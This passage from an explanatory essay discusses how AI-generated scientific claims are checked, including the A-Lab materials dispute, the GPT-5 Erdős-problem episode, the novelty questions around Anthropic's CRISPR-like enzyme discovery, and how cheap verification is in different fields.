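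A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it passes 98% of the true candidates that passed the first check and 80% of the false ones, about 18 true candidates and 39 false ones remain, and the share that are true rises only from 27% to 31%. Asking a second AI model often adds little for this reason, because models share errors, as in the tests where agents agreed with each other more than with the measurements.

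Co-Scientist's internal ranking has the same weakness. Its agents compare hypotheses in a tournament, and the ratings of the best ones rose the longer the system ran. But agents based on the same model both wrote and judged the hypotheses, so a rising rating may partly reflect that model's biases, which don't affect the result of a test on leukaemia cells.

Independence is also why the kernels that checked the Riemann proof differed so much. Running one kernel twice would catch a hardware fault but not a bug in the kernel. Con-ron guards against bugs in con-leche's compiler, while kernels written separately by other people also guard against mistakes in con-leche's design.

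### The A-Lab dispute

An early dispute over AI and new materials shows how a physical test can share an error with the prediction it tests. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Szymanski and colleagues, reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The targets were chosen using calculations from the Materials Project and Google DeepMind.

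To identify each product by X-ray diffraction, the robots fired X-rays at the powder, and software compared the resulting pattern of peaks with the one expected for the target. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

One of their main objections was that the calculations treated each element in a crystal as having its own fixed positions. Many real materials are disordered, meaning that two elements share the same positions at random. The disordered version of a predicted "new" compound is often a material that chemists already know, and its diffraction pattern can be similar to that of the ordered version. The software was looking for the ordered structure that the calculations predicted, so it was ill-suited to detecting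 errors in those calculations.

The A-Lab's leaders replied that they had aimed to show that a robot could make predicted compounds, and conceded that a human expert could analyse the patterns better. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, and its title no longer calls the materials novel. The robots made real materials, but the dispute was about what those materials were and whether anyone had made them before.

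### True but not new

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is new, because a correct proof of an old theorem also passes. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and the executive deleted the announcement.

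The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful because Bloom had missed them. The only false claim, that they were new, came from a person who misread the word "open". AI has since helped solve Erdős problems that really were open. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, dates the first such results on its timeline to January 2026.

The episode shows the main limit of a literature search, which can prove that a claim is old by finding a single earlier paper but can't prove that it is new, because no one has a complete list of past discoveries. Co-Scientist searches only open-access papers, so it can miss work behind paywalls. It also rarely finds negative results, which scientists often don't publish, so a drug that somebody tried and abandoned can look new. A search can also miss older work that is in another language or uses different terms.

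Novelty is often a matter of degree. Gottweis and colleagues describe KIRA6 as a completely novel candidate for leukaemia. Co-Scientist's own review rated the candidate's novelty as moderate, because KIRA6 blocks a protein that other researchers had already studied in this leukaemia, though not with this drug.

Date cut-offs test only whether a model could have memorised the answer. Anthropic's protein tests included two targets from design competitions so recent that they could hardly have been in the training data. But results often appear in preprints, talks or databases before their publication date, as with many of the GNoME materials. A cut-off also proves nothing if the model can search the web, and it can't rule out that someone solved the problem decades ago.

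The safest way to test whether an AI system can make a valid new prediction is to use a result that researchers have found but not published. Gottweis and colleagues did this with a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which a research group had already answered in unpublished work. Within two days, the AI system Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's answer, that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses to get into new hosts. This is good evidence that the system didn't copy the answer, but weaker evidence that it could have made the discovery alone, because the researchers chose a question they knew had an answer, and their earlier papers may have contained hints.

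Unpublished work can also make it harder to judge novelty. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery essentially the same as unpublished work there (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude.

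Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, and he didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026). A literature search couldn't have settled the matter, because there was no paper to find, and outsiders can't inspect the training data or the conversations.

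If Claude's search was independent, two groups found the same system separately, which makes the finding more credible but less new. If information passed from one group to the other, their agreement adds little credibility. In either case, the overlap doesn't show what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October.

### Where checks are cheap and decisive

How much harm hallucinations do in a field depends largely on how easily people there can test a claim.

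| Field | Usual check | Main cost | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Computing time | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Code | Tests, sometimes a proof | Low for tests, higher for proofs | Untested cases, or a wrong specification |
| Materials | Calculation, then synthesis | Making and identifying a sample | Whether it is useful |
| Biology | Experiments, then trials if it is a drug | Months or years of work | Whether the result holds in patients |
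| History | Surviving documents and objects | Expert time | Often the claim itself |
| Forecasts | Waiting for the event | Time | Whether the stated probability was right |

In mathematics, a model that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can still be very useful, because a program can discard the failures and keep the one valid proof. The number of errors per discovery hardly matters when each test takes almost no effort. The main limit becomes the attention of people who can judge whether a theorem means what its author intended, and whether it is new and interesting.

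Code can also be proved correct, but most programmers rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to try. A proof can cover every case, but writing one used to take a great deal of work. Langley cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about ten times as long to prove correct as to design and write. AI models that write proofs could do much of that work, though someone still has to specify what the program should do.

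Materials scientists run the easier checks on a predicted material first and the decisive ones later. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* had seven models search for new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven found candidates that passed the computational checks, and the best model averaged four per run. Only one candidate across all the models had a plausible method for making it in a laboratory.

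Historical claims can be impossible to settle, so a wrong one could circulate indefinitely. If a model names the author of an anonymous pamphlet, historians can compare the writing with that person's other work, but a letter that would decide the matter may have been lost centuries ago. The author's identity is also close to an arbitrary fact, so general knowledge of the period may narrow the possibilities without identifying the author.

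Checking a forecast takes little effort once the outcome is known, but people need to judge the forecast before then. One outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right. With 25 forecasts of 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 9 percentage points, so it takes roughly that many to distinguish a model whose forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose forecasts come true half the time.
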